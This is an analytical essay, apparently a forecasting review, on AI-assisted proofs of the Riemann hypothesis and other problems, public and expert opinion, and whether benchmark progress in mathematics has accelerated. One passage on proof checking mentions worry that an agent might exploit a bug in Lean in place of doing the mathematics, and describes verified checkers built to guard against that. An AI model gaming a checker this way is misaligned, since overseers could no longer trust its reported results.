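The trick does not carry over easily to primes. To recognise a repeated zero, you differentiate the polynomial and check whether the derivative is also zero there, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeats with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed that counting the primes up to X should take about √X lifts, or about a thousand for the primes below a million. Alpöge expected this proposal to astonish other mathematicians.

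His note is the best evidence of who did what. By his account, he saw how to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then moved well ahead of him as they neared the end, making dozens of suggestions like the one about √X. His timeline covers about six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI released a result related to Stepanov's method, to 16 November, when the generalised proof was complete. He had already been working with Claude for months before that.

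Torres notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted this repeated expert guidance with OpenAI's October release, in which most proofs took a single prompt. Alpöge is an unusually strong guide and works for the company that makes Claude, so his account of how the work was divided is hard to test and not independent. OpenAI's agents failed to settle the hypothesis in September without an expert steering them, but this is weak evidence that Alpöge's guidance mattered, because they used a different model and had only days.

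### Checking a proof that nobody had read

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release. Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical results. The accuracy of the formal statement was less of a concern than for the classification of finite simple groups, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined carefully. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

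That left the possibility of a bug in Lean. AI models had become good at finding such bugs during 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has never seen an agent try this without being told to. But he had spent part of that summer writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The communities used it and a second checker of the same kind, along with Lean's own kernel and several other checkers written in different programming languages. The guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent, as nearly all of mathematics does.

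Little reason remains to doubt the theorem, but at first nobody could explain it. Written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

People began to fix this within days, mostly with AI drafting the text. A team at Anthropic cut the code to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, directed three AI models in writing a 265-page explanation, then produced a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Another mathematician published a 73-page account with a list of the steps still taken on trust. So the original proof was far longer than necessary, though reading the 45-page outline is not enough to understand every step.

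On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, the Italian mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished 940-page manuscript of a rival proof, written without AI after nearly 12 years of work. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, which human referees might have needed months or years to establish.

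### How much of the miss came from rules and old forecasts

The forecasts of these results differ in what they required, which makes some of the misses look larger than they were.

| Forecast | When made | Central date | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: a problem of the Millennium type | 2024 | about 2054 | None reported |
| Metaculus: AI alone solves a Millennium problem | June 2026 | December 2035 | No human help; a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof |
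| Metaculus: the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | about 2035 | A human proof would also count |
| Tao: the Riemann hypothesis | October 2026 | about 2050 | People and AI working together |

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) sets the strictest conditions. The Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify because Alpöge contributed to it, and the Navier–Stokes paper can't qualify until a journal publishes it. But even if forecasters allowed three years for peer review, their median implied that AI would find its proof at the end of 2032, six years later than it did. They also gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030, so they had not ruled out an early result.

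The LEAP experts' forecasts are best judged by the probability they implied for a proof by September 2026, about a year after the experts answered. Assuming a constant monthly chance, the median expert's 20% by 2030 implies about 4% if the expert ignored the two-year rule and about 6.5% if the expert applied it in full. The rule therefore explains only two or three percentage points of the experts' miss. Mayland's 40% implies 14% by September 2026.

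The method that gives 2054 as the AI researchers' date also gives about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, so their forecast is closer to LEAP's than the date suggests. One event that a group gave a 4% to 7% chance is only modest evidence that the group was too cautious. The solution of a second Millennium problem within three months makes the evidence somewhat stronger, though the two results are not independent.

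Old forecasts probably explain more of the Metaculus dates. Many users make a forecast and never return to it, so Mowshowitz assumes that active forecasters expected the Riemann proof somewhat before 2035, though nowhere near 2026. The question about AI working alone has the same problem. Its median moved from June 2035 to December 2035 between November 2025 and June 2026, a period that included First Proof and the unit distance result. With about 20 forecasters, a few people leaving or joining could cause that.

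Forecasts made just before the results were also far too slow, and they cannot be excused in the same way. Tao gave his date after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Brown's team did not expect success in the week it came. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance that this kind of attempt on the Riemann hypothesis would work within 40 days, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The short window justified a low estimate, but not that much confidence. Reviewing the error, Claude concluded that it should have treated the question as a hint that something had already happened.

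Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann result is an answer to the objection that AI solves only the famous problems that happen to be easy for it. He says people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is a fair answer, although four of the Clay Institute's problems remain open and a skilled human guided the proof.

### P versus NP

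One of those four, P versus NP, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Suppose you have 100 numbers and want to know whether some of them add up to exactly a million. You can check any proposed selection by adding its numbers, but finding one by trial and error could mean testing about 10³⁰ selections. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, but proving this would require ruling out every possible fast method for at least one problem in NP.

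In November 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for a solution was September 2072. A year later, bettors on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, raised the chance of a solution before 2028 from about 5% to over 50% in roughly a week. During that week Alpöge released the Riemann proof, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture about the permanent, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP.

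A jump from 5% to 50% moves the odds from 19-to-1 against to even, so the week's news would have to be 19 times as likely if someone settles P versus NP before 2028 as if nobody does. That is hard to justify unless 5% was already too low. If the right starting point was 15%, the news would need to be only about six times as likely. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but still calls the new price an overreaction. He also considers 16% too high for a verified solution by the end of 2026, then 37 days away, and the prices for 2029 and later too low.

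Some of the buyers may have been acting on rumours. Patrick McKenzie, a finance writer who drew attention to the price, said he had not traded, partly because he doubted that he had better private information than the buyers. That is a reasonable worry for anyone betting against the market, because OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project began with a rumour that turned out to be well founded. But no proof had appeared by early December.

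Specialists also disagree about how close a solution to P versus NP is. Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog on 25 November that, for the first time, he felt a proof that P and NP differ was close. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also believes that they differ, but wrote in December that he saw no promising approach and did not expect a proof in his lifetime, whether from a person or a machine. The Riemann proof grew out of an argument for an easier, related problem that mathematicians had solved decades before. Valiant's conjecture, which is related to P versus NP, has now been solved, but nobody has yet found a way to use that result to settle P versus NP.

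## What mathematicians and the general public believe about the pace

Aaronson and Fortnow both know well the problem they disagree about, but most people have never had a reason to think about AI and mathematics, and pollsters rarely ask them about it. The 2026 national polls below cover AI in general, and none of the results are about mathematics. They measure three things that are easy to confuse: how worried people are about AI, how much they know about it, and whether its pace matches what they expected.

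### Polls of the general public

Only one of these polls, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked about expectations. Of the 1,397 American adults it surveyed by telephone between 19 and 23 March, 51% said AI development was moving faster than people had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast.

People who had expected slower progress (51%) outnumbered those who had expected faster progress (8%) by more than six to one. Most of the dated forecasts about mathematics also underestimated the pace. But hardly anyone writes down what they expect from AI, so the answers depend on memory, and some of the 38% may never have had an expectation. Education made little difference. Among people with a four-year degree, 53% said progress had been faster than they expected, compared with 50% of everyone else.

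Other pollsters asked whether AI is advancing too fast, which is a different question because someone who had predicted today's systems exactly could still think they had arrived too soon. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 people, far more than Quinnipiac did. In its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 16% were not sure. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May and 65% on a similar question three weeks later.

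| Poll of US adults, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among people with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |

In all three polls, about three quarters of the people who had an opinion thought AI was moving too fast. The headline figures seem to rise and then fall mostly because the share of people with no opinion differed between polls. OpenAI announced its unit distance result between the two YouGov polls, with no visible effect on the answers.

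### Worry and knowledge are separate from expectations

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share who had used AI to research a topic also rose, from 37% to 51%.

Worry about AI does not seem to come from knowing little about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew's full report on its February survey, likewise found that views leaned negative, even among younger adults, while more people were using chatbots.

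Worry about AI also doesn't match opinions about its speed. In YouGov's early May poll, adults under 30 were the least likely to say that AI was moving too fast (64%, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over), but they were more likely than older people to worry that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on.

Pollsters mostly measure knowledge of AI by asking people to rate their own, which doesn't show whether they know what AI can do. The results also depend on the answers offered. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, while in a Quinnipiac poll, 45% said they knew a great deal or a good amount.

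Gallup came closer by asking whether AI does particular tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. Since 2023, the share who say "worse" has fallen by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the change went to "about as well" and very little to "better". The task closest to mathematics was helping students with homework, which 29% said AI does better than people, up from 26%. Solving a problem and teaching a child to solve it are different skills, so that answer is not necessarily out of date. But the question compares AI with "people" in general, so it can't show whether the public thinks AI has caught up with experts.

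The best evidence on what the public expects in mathematics comes from LEAP. Its public participants expected slower progress on FrontierMath than its experts did, but gave about the same chance of a Millennium Prize problem being solved. These participants are more engaged than most Americans, but engagement may not make forecasts much more accurate, since the educated members of the public in the XPT forecast far less accurately than its other participants.

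### Mathematicians at the 2026 Congress

Mathematicians had much more reason to follow the subject. The International Congress of Mathematicians met in Philadelphia in July 2026, two months after the unit distance result and just before OpenAI published its ten solutions. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians there, from new graduate students to winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The reporter chose whom to interview, so the interviews show the range of opinion better than they show how common each view was.

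Many of the mathematicians were optimistic about their own work, at least for the next few years, which surprised the reporter. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who had just won a Fields Medal, expects mathematicians to supply new theories and frameworks while AI fills in the technical details. He thinks mathematicians will count more things as technical details as AI improves.

Jordan Ellenberg described a precedent for this in a 2014 book. Once a laptop can do a calculation, he wrote, nobody calls it research any more, and mathematicians move on to something the laptop can't do. He made an exception for machines that completely surpass human mental powers.

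Jacob Tsimerman, another of the new medallists, thinks this exception is close. He said AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do now, and he announced at the Congress that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Several people told the reporter that AI would not be good at building theories, meaning inventing new definitions and frameworks. Tsimerman replied that sceptics had made similar predictions before, first that a program able to talk would never do mathematics, and then that one able to do contest problems would never do research.

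A few predictions have failed, but the next could still be right, because inventing a theory may be harder for AI to learn than proving a stated theorem. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI sympathised with Tsimerman's complaint that mathematicians judge today's models without considering where they are heading. But he thought the evidence was consistent with AI reaching a limit before it could produce fundamentally new ideas.

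The results of the following four months fit Tsimerman's view better than the optimists', because the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis can hardly be called technical details. But his claim covers everything mathematicians do, including choosing good questions and explaining the answers, and these results are weaker evidence about those two tasks. He also gave no date, so nobody can score "very shortly" as a forecast.

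How people used AI may explain some of the calm. The most common use at the Congress was to find techniques in unfamiliar parts of the literature. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said colleagues feel less threatened by a powerful search engine than by a system that proves theorems. Others used AI for one part of a larger project. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez needed an example of a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules) and had ChatGPT construct it. He thought the example would have been very hard to find otherwise.

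Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University who pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex, was the heaviest user the reporter met, but even he kept AI in a supporting role. He decides what a project is about and which methods to use before he asks Codex to prove anything. That is sensible, but someone who never gives a model a whole problem will not find out whether it can solve one. Litt blamed his own bad bet on misjudging what existing models could do, and people who use AI mainly as a search engine could easily make the same mistake.

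### How quickly one lecturer's slides went out of date

Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney gave a public lecture at the Congress and afterwards wrote up notes, *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026). In them he recalls that in early May he prepared several slides to persuade mathematicians that language models could sometimes be useful in research. Four months later he found it incredible that he had thought this necessary.

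He also admits to an earlier error. By 2026 most mathematicians had asked a language model a question and got a useful answer, but only two years earlier he and many others had predicted that this would not be possible. This is his recollection rather than a recorded forecast, but it is a more damaging admission than having predicted too late a date for a famous theorem, because it concerns whether the models would be useful for ordinary questions.

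Williamson avoids detailed predictions. He expects significant change that mathematicians will find hard to adapt to, and his best guess is that models will become more capable over the coming months and years. In a footnote, he says these points were less obvious in July than when he finished the notes.

### Terence Tao on proofs that nobody understands

In his lecture at the Congress, Terence Tao discussed what mathematicians should want from AI. He listed several reasons for doing research, including solving problems, understanding the world and building a community. For a long time mathematicians didn't have to choose between these goals, because someone who solved a hard problem usually came to understand it better and got to know others working on it. AI can separate the goals by supplying a solution without the understanding or the community. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to state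 more clearly which goals matter, so that they don't pursue new proofs at the expense of understanding.

William Thurston described a similar case in 1994 that didn't involve AI. Early in his career he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but he was much less successful at communicating the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the subject, and it soon died out as an active field. Thurston concluded that people had wanted personal understanding more than answers.

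Timothy Gowers fears the same outcome on a larger scale, with a vast literature and no community of experts who share an understanding of it. Litt is more hopeful. He imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with guides who can explain the proofs, and thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and immediately start trying to understand them. His optimism depends on good guides, though, and several of the autumn's proofs came without any.

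Tao told his audience that mathematics was "very, very close" to having a major result that computers had verified and no human could explain. He was right within months. Almost nobody understood the Unique Games proof when OpenAI released it in October, and the Riemann proof in November was an even clearer example. But foreseeing such proofs did not help Tao judge which problems they would solve. In October, he still did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until around 2050.

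### Bruce Schneier on the limits of the results

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, and a co-author argued in August that experienced academic mathematicians were still far more capable than AI. They wrote in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that AI's results so far were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques, and that none had required an extensive new theory.

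The essay's best example is the unit distance conjecture. Most mathematicians believed it, so they tried to prove it. The counterexample uses algebraic number theory, and the essay argues that an expert in that field would probably have found it by looking. But no such expert had any particular reason to look. A language model is trained on text about both algebraic number theory and discrete geometry, so it does not depend on an expert in one happening to work on a problem in the other.

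This is a good explanation of why AI found the counterexample first, although it is easy to say in hindsight that a suitable expert would have found it. It also implies that AI could make many discoveries without inventing new theory, because there must be many other problems that the right specialist has never tried.

The October release made part of the essay out of date, since only about a fifth of its results were counterexamples. The essay's point about theories has held up better. The code central to the Unique Games proof was new to specialists, but a new construction in one proof falls short of a framework that other mathematicians can build on.

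Despite its title, the essay does not predict slow progress. The two writers are confident that AI will eventually have the creativity they find missing. They don't know whether this will take months, years or decades, but they guess "sooner rather than later". Someone could agree with everything they wrote about August and still have expected the November results.

### The survey of graduate students and postdocs

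Avigad told a reporter in Philadelphia that younger mathematicians are generally more anxious because they are less established. The best evidence on this comes from *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey by three MIT graduate students and postdocs. It received answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs.

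The form opened on 17 September 2026, nine days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and closed on 8 October. Almost all respondents had answered before the mass release of 6 October.

The main result came from asking respondents whether they had become more or less likely, over the previous couple of months, to stay in academic mathematics after their PhD or postdoc. Of the 266 who answered, 69.9% said they had become less likely.

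That number describes only the people who responded, not all young mathematicians. The organisers asked colleagues to forward the form to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and through group chats. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn that their own views may have affected the questions and which groups they contacted.

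The question also treats a fall from 90% to 85% the same as a fall from 90% to 10%. It does not mention AI, although it followed a question that did, and one respondent noted that the job market was already depressing.

The question is mainly about careers, and people who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree about what will happen to their jobs. One respondent thought it equally plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI or fewer because AI could do most of the work. Another feared that administrators would compare $2,000 of computing with a $40,000 postdoc (the respondent didn't specify the currency) and choose the cheaper option, whether or not it was as good. Others worried that AI would solve a problem they had spent months on, or did not enjoy doing mathematics with it.

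One respondent pointed out that the survey never asked how competent people thought AI was, and called AI "deeply incompetent at original research". Another, answering in the same three weeks, wrote that AI had made them faster but might overtake them within a year or so, even at choosing problems and seeing the big picture. The two may have used different models, or used them differently, but inexperience is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, since 227 of the 268 respondents listed tasks for which they used AI. Of the 181 who explained how they paid for a subscription, 62% paid at least partly themselves.

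The survey also asked whether people would still want a mathematical career if their main creative task became "proof digestion", meaning all the work between formally checking a proof and the community understanding it deeply. Some respondents welcomed this prospect, which is close to the future that Tao discussed. One had never cared much about personally extending the frontier and just wanted to know the answers. Another suspected that people with tenure were leading this conversation, and could not imagine anyone funding proof digestion on a large scale. A third objected to the term as the AI companies' vocabulary.

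The organisers write that models are improving faster "than most of us were prepared for". They based this on their experience of the field, not on answers to their questions.

### Has opinion caught up?

To find out whether beliefs had changed, LEAP asked the same people the same question again in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their answers with those from the summer of 2025.

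The repeated question was about AI's effect on society by 2040, measured on the statistician Nate Silver's scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Forecasters gave each level a probability, and the institute used these to calculate an average.

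| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed roughly half the gap between them. The public's forecasts barely changed, so the gap between the public and the experts grew. Large individual changes partly cancel out in these averages, since 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by as much. The scale also measures AI's importance rather than its speed, so a person could raise their forecast without expecting AI's effects to arrive any sooner.

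The same wave added questions about speed, including two on METR's time horizon for software tasks. When the survey opened, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median forecast.

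The experts' forecast was almost exactly what METR's long-run trend implied. With 8.4 months to go and a doubling time of seven months,

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

With a doubling time of four months, the answer would have been about 6.4 hours. Todd, answering as a LEAP panellist, forecast six hours.

Forecasts for later years implied even slower progress. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the public's median was 2037. Even the seven-month trend, continued from 1.5 hours, would reach eight hours in about September 2027. The experts' two medians imply that progress would slow sharply after 2026, with the horizon taking more than two years to double. The experts had assumed a similar slowdown on FrontierMath the year before.

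Superforecasters gave 2028, two years earlier than the experts. They also expected artificial general intelligence slightly earlier. LEAP defined this here as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the XPT four years earlier, superforecasters had been more sceptical about AI than the experts, so this is a real change, although the people and the questions were different.

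The public expected the slowest progress and was also the least optimistic about the results. About 70% of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. This is another reason not to read polls about worry as forecasts of pace.

LEAP's next two waves did not repeat the questions about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime. For the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, participants predicted outcomes such as life expectancy assuming slow or rapid AI progress, but did not have to say which they expected. That wave closed on 7 July, two months before the Navier–Stokes proof.

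## Whether progress in mathematics has accelerated

LEAP's experts expected AI's gains on FrontierMath and on METR's software tasks to slow down, but so far the gains haven't slowed. That doesn't show that progress has accelerated, because it could be fast but steady. A system that solves ten more problems every month is improving quickly, but its progress is accelerating only if the monthly gain keeps growing.

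### Measuring gains on a scale with limits

Percentage scores make acceleration hard to judge because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose that an AI model has ability θ, a problem has difficulty b, and the chance p that the model solves the problem is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

Rearranging gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a solution. If all the problems on a test are about equally hard, each extra point of ability adds one to the log-odds whatever the previous score, but the change in the percentage solved depends on that score. A model that starts four points below the problems' difficulty and gains one point a year would score 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% in successive years. Measured by percentages alone, its progress would appear to speed up and then slow down, although its ability rose steadily.

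Here are four of the best reported scores on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3.

| Date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | −3.9 |
| December 2024 | 25.2% | −1.1 |
| December 2025 | 40.7% | −0.4 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.8 |

The log-odds rose by about 0.7 over 2025, or 0.06 a month, and by about 3.1 in the first nine months of 2026, or 0.35 a month. Progress therefore seems to have become almost six times as fast.

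### What could imitate acceleration

That result depends heavily on the date of one announcement. OpenAI announced o3's score of 25.2% on 20 December 2024. If the company had waited two weeks, the record at the start of 2025 would have been 2%, and the gain for the year would have been about 3.5 instead of 0.7.

The test also changed in June 2026. Errors in the old version might have kept even a perfect solver well below 100%. If the highest possible score was c, a fairer measure of an old score p is ln(p/(c − p)). Nobody knows c, but 70% is a plausible value to try. The table shows the monthly gain in log-odds before and after the end of 2025.

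| Start of the earlier period | Old maximum of 100% | Old maximum of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, at 25.2% | 0.06, then 0.35 | 0.08, then 0.27 |
| November 2024, at 2% | 0.27, then 0.35 | 0.30, then 0.27 |

Depending on these two choices, progress either became almost six times as fast or did not accelerate at all. The November starting point is also a problem because small differences in score near 0% or 100% make large differences in log-odds. Scores of 1% and 3% differ by 1.1 in log-odds, more than the whole gain in 2025 measured from o3's score.

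Log-odds also don't solve the problem of clustered difficulty. On a test with 40 fairly easy problems, 54 hard ones of similar difficulty and six nearly impossible ones, a steadily improving system would stall at around 40% and then rise quickly to 94%.

Finally, developers can raise a score by using more computing power on each problem. Majority voting raised Minerva's score on MATH from 33.6% to 50.3%, a gain of 0.7 in log-odds, with the same model. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* discusses this explanation for METR's results. One reader suggests checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can do. The same check would be useful for FrontierMath.

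### Older mathematics benchmarks

The same calculation gives mixed results on three other tests.

| Benchmark | Period | Change in best score | Log-odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | March 2021 to June 2022 | 6.9% to 50.3% | 0.17 |
| MATH | June 2022 to June 2023 | 50.3% to 69.6% | 0.07 |
| MATH | June 2023 to January 2025 | 69.6% to 94.8% | 0.11 |
| miniF2F | August 2021 to August 2024 | 29.2% to 63.5% | 0.04 |
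| miniF2F | August 2024 to July 2025 | 63.5% to 99.6% | 0.45 |
| PutnamBench | July 2024 to April 2025 | 1 problem to 7.4% | 0.44 |
| PutnamBench | April to December 2025 | 7.4% to 88% | 0.56 |

Progress on MATH was fastest at the start, when Minerva appeared. On miniF2F, progress became about ten times as fast after August 2024. This speed-up does not depend on a single problem. A score of 99.6% means one failure in 244 problems, and a second failure would lower the later rate from 0.45 to 0.39. But the factor of ten is unreliable because the systems made very different numbers of attempts. PutnamBench is too recent to show what happened before 2024, and the rate of progress on it has not changed much since.

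### Epoch AI's indices

Combining many tests reduces the influence of any single one. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a version of the formula above, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Models that took different tests can then get comparable scores, as long as the tests overlap enough. The scale is arbitrary, set by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

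Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. However, the early estimates are uncertain. For example, GPT-3.5's score is 119, with a range from 104 to 122.

That index covers AI in general, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also includes one for mathematics, which combines the hardest MATH problems, FrontierMath, practice papers for an American competition and results from MathArena. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, added another data point and repeated the test. Predicting later results is harder than fitting a curve to results that are already known.

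Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, best predicted progress in mathematics, in AI generally and in METR's time horizons. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The conclusion held when the researchers filled in the days between record scores to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

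A fourth index, built from unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this kind of work. The speed-up may therefore be limited to tasks that computers can grade and that companies train for, which include most mathematics benchmarks.

The main weakness is that several curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so the data can't show whether progress changed speed once, in 2024, or has kept accelerating. The data also stop in April 2026, before most of the famous results.

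In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics, which allows a rough check. If the scale is the same as in April, AI gained 20 points in the 13½ months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and another 20 in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, a fast but steady pace. Claude models have usually been weaker at mathematics than at other things, so the best mathematical model of June 2024 may have scored slightly above 130, which would make the earlier gain smaller. The first period also includes the one-off jump to reasoning models, and nearly saturated tests may have hidden some of the latest gain.

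The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, gives another reason to doubt that AI progress keeps accelerating. The general index rose about twice as fast from 2024 because OpenAI's models improved faster, while the rate for Anthropic's models didn't double until late 2025. On this reading, each company had one speed-up, when it began training reasoning models at scale. Anyone who followed only the best score from any company could mistake these two speed-ups for continuing acceleration.

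### METR's time horizons

METR (2026) estimates that the length of tasks models complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. Task length therefore grows about 3.6-fold a year at the long-run rate and sevenfold at the recent one. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

A time horizon is better evidence of acceleration than a benchmark score because it has no upper limit. But to measure longer horizons, METR needs tasks that the newest models can't do, and it has nearly run out of them. By April 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 17 hours, according to Globaia, but METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are less reliable. The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023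 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same.

The larger weakness for mathematics is that most of METR's tasks are in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concentrates on skills useful for AI research. Its results support the view that training methods improved around 2024, but can't show how much AI's progress in proving theorems sped up.

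### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that does not depend on solving tasks. Before a language model learns to reason or answer questions, it learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

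OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to METR's plot of these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This is the sharpest acceleration in any of the measures, but it is poor evidence about mathematics. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, AI went from struggling with the MATH benchmark to solving 40% of FrontierMath. Most of that improvement came from later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, confirms that loss leaves out reinforcement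 learning, the stage that produces reasoning models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compares downloadable reasoning models with the same loss. He estimates that their scores on Epoch AI's general index still rose about half as fast as the overall trend. The result may not hold for companies' private models.

The sharp bend may also be a one-off recovery rather than a lasting change of pace. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of ordinary research at once. gw does not claim to know this, but considers it the default explanation.

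METR has since looked at why its own capability index and Epoch AI's show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model with better pretraining might therefore show its advantage only in long attempts at hard problems. That would matter for research mathematics, where companies run models for days.

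### Counting solved problems

None of these measures counts new mathematics. METR's *Q* (August 2026), a note on how much discovery has accelerated, tried to count it using lists of open problems that mathematicians had compiled before AI could solve any of them.

| List | Solved without AI | Solved with AI by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| David Hilbert's problems (1900) | 12, the last in 1998 | 0 |
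| Stephen Smale's problems (1998) | 4 | 1 |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 1 | 0 |
| The Open Problems Project, in computational geometry | 17, of which 13 by 2010 | 0 |
| Ben Green's 100 problems (2018) | 13 from 2019 to 2025 | 1, and half of another |

METR called this weak evidence of acceleration, which is fair. Green's list had 13 solutions in seven years. That rate would produce about 1.2 in the next eight months. Three appeared, counting the half-solved problem and one that METR does not attribute to AI. If solutions arrive independently at the earlier rate, three or more would appear in eight months about 13% of the time.

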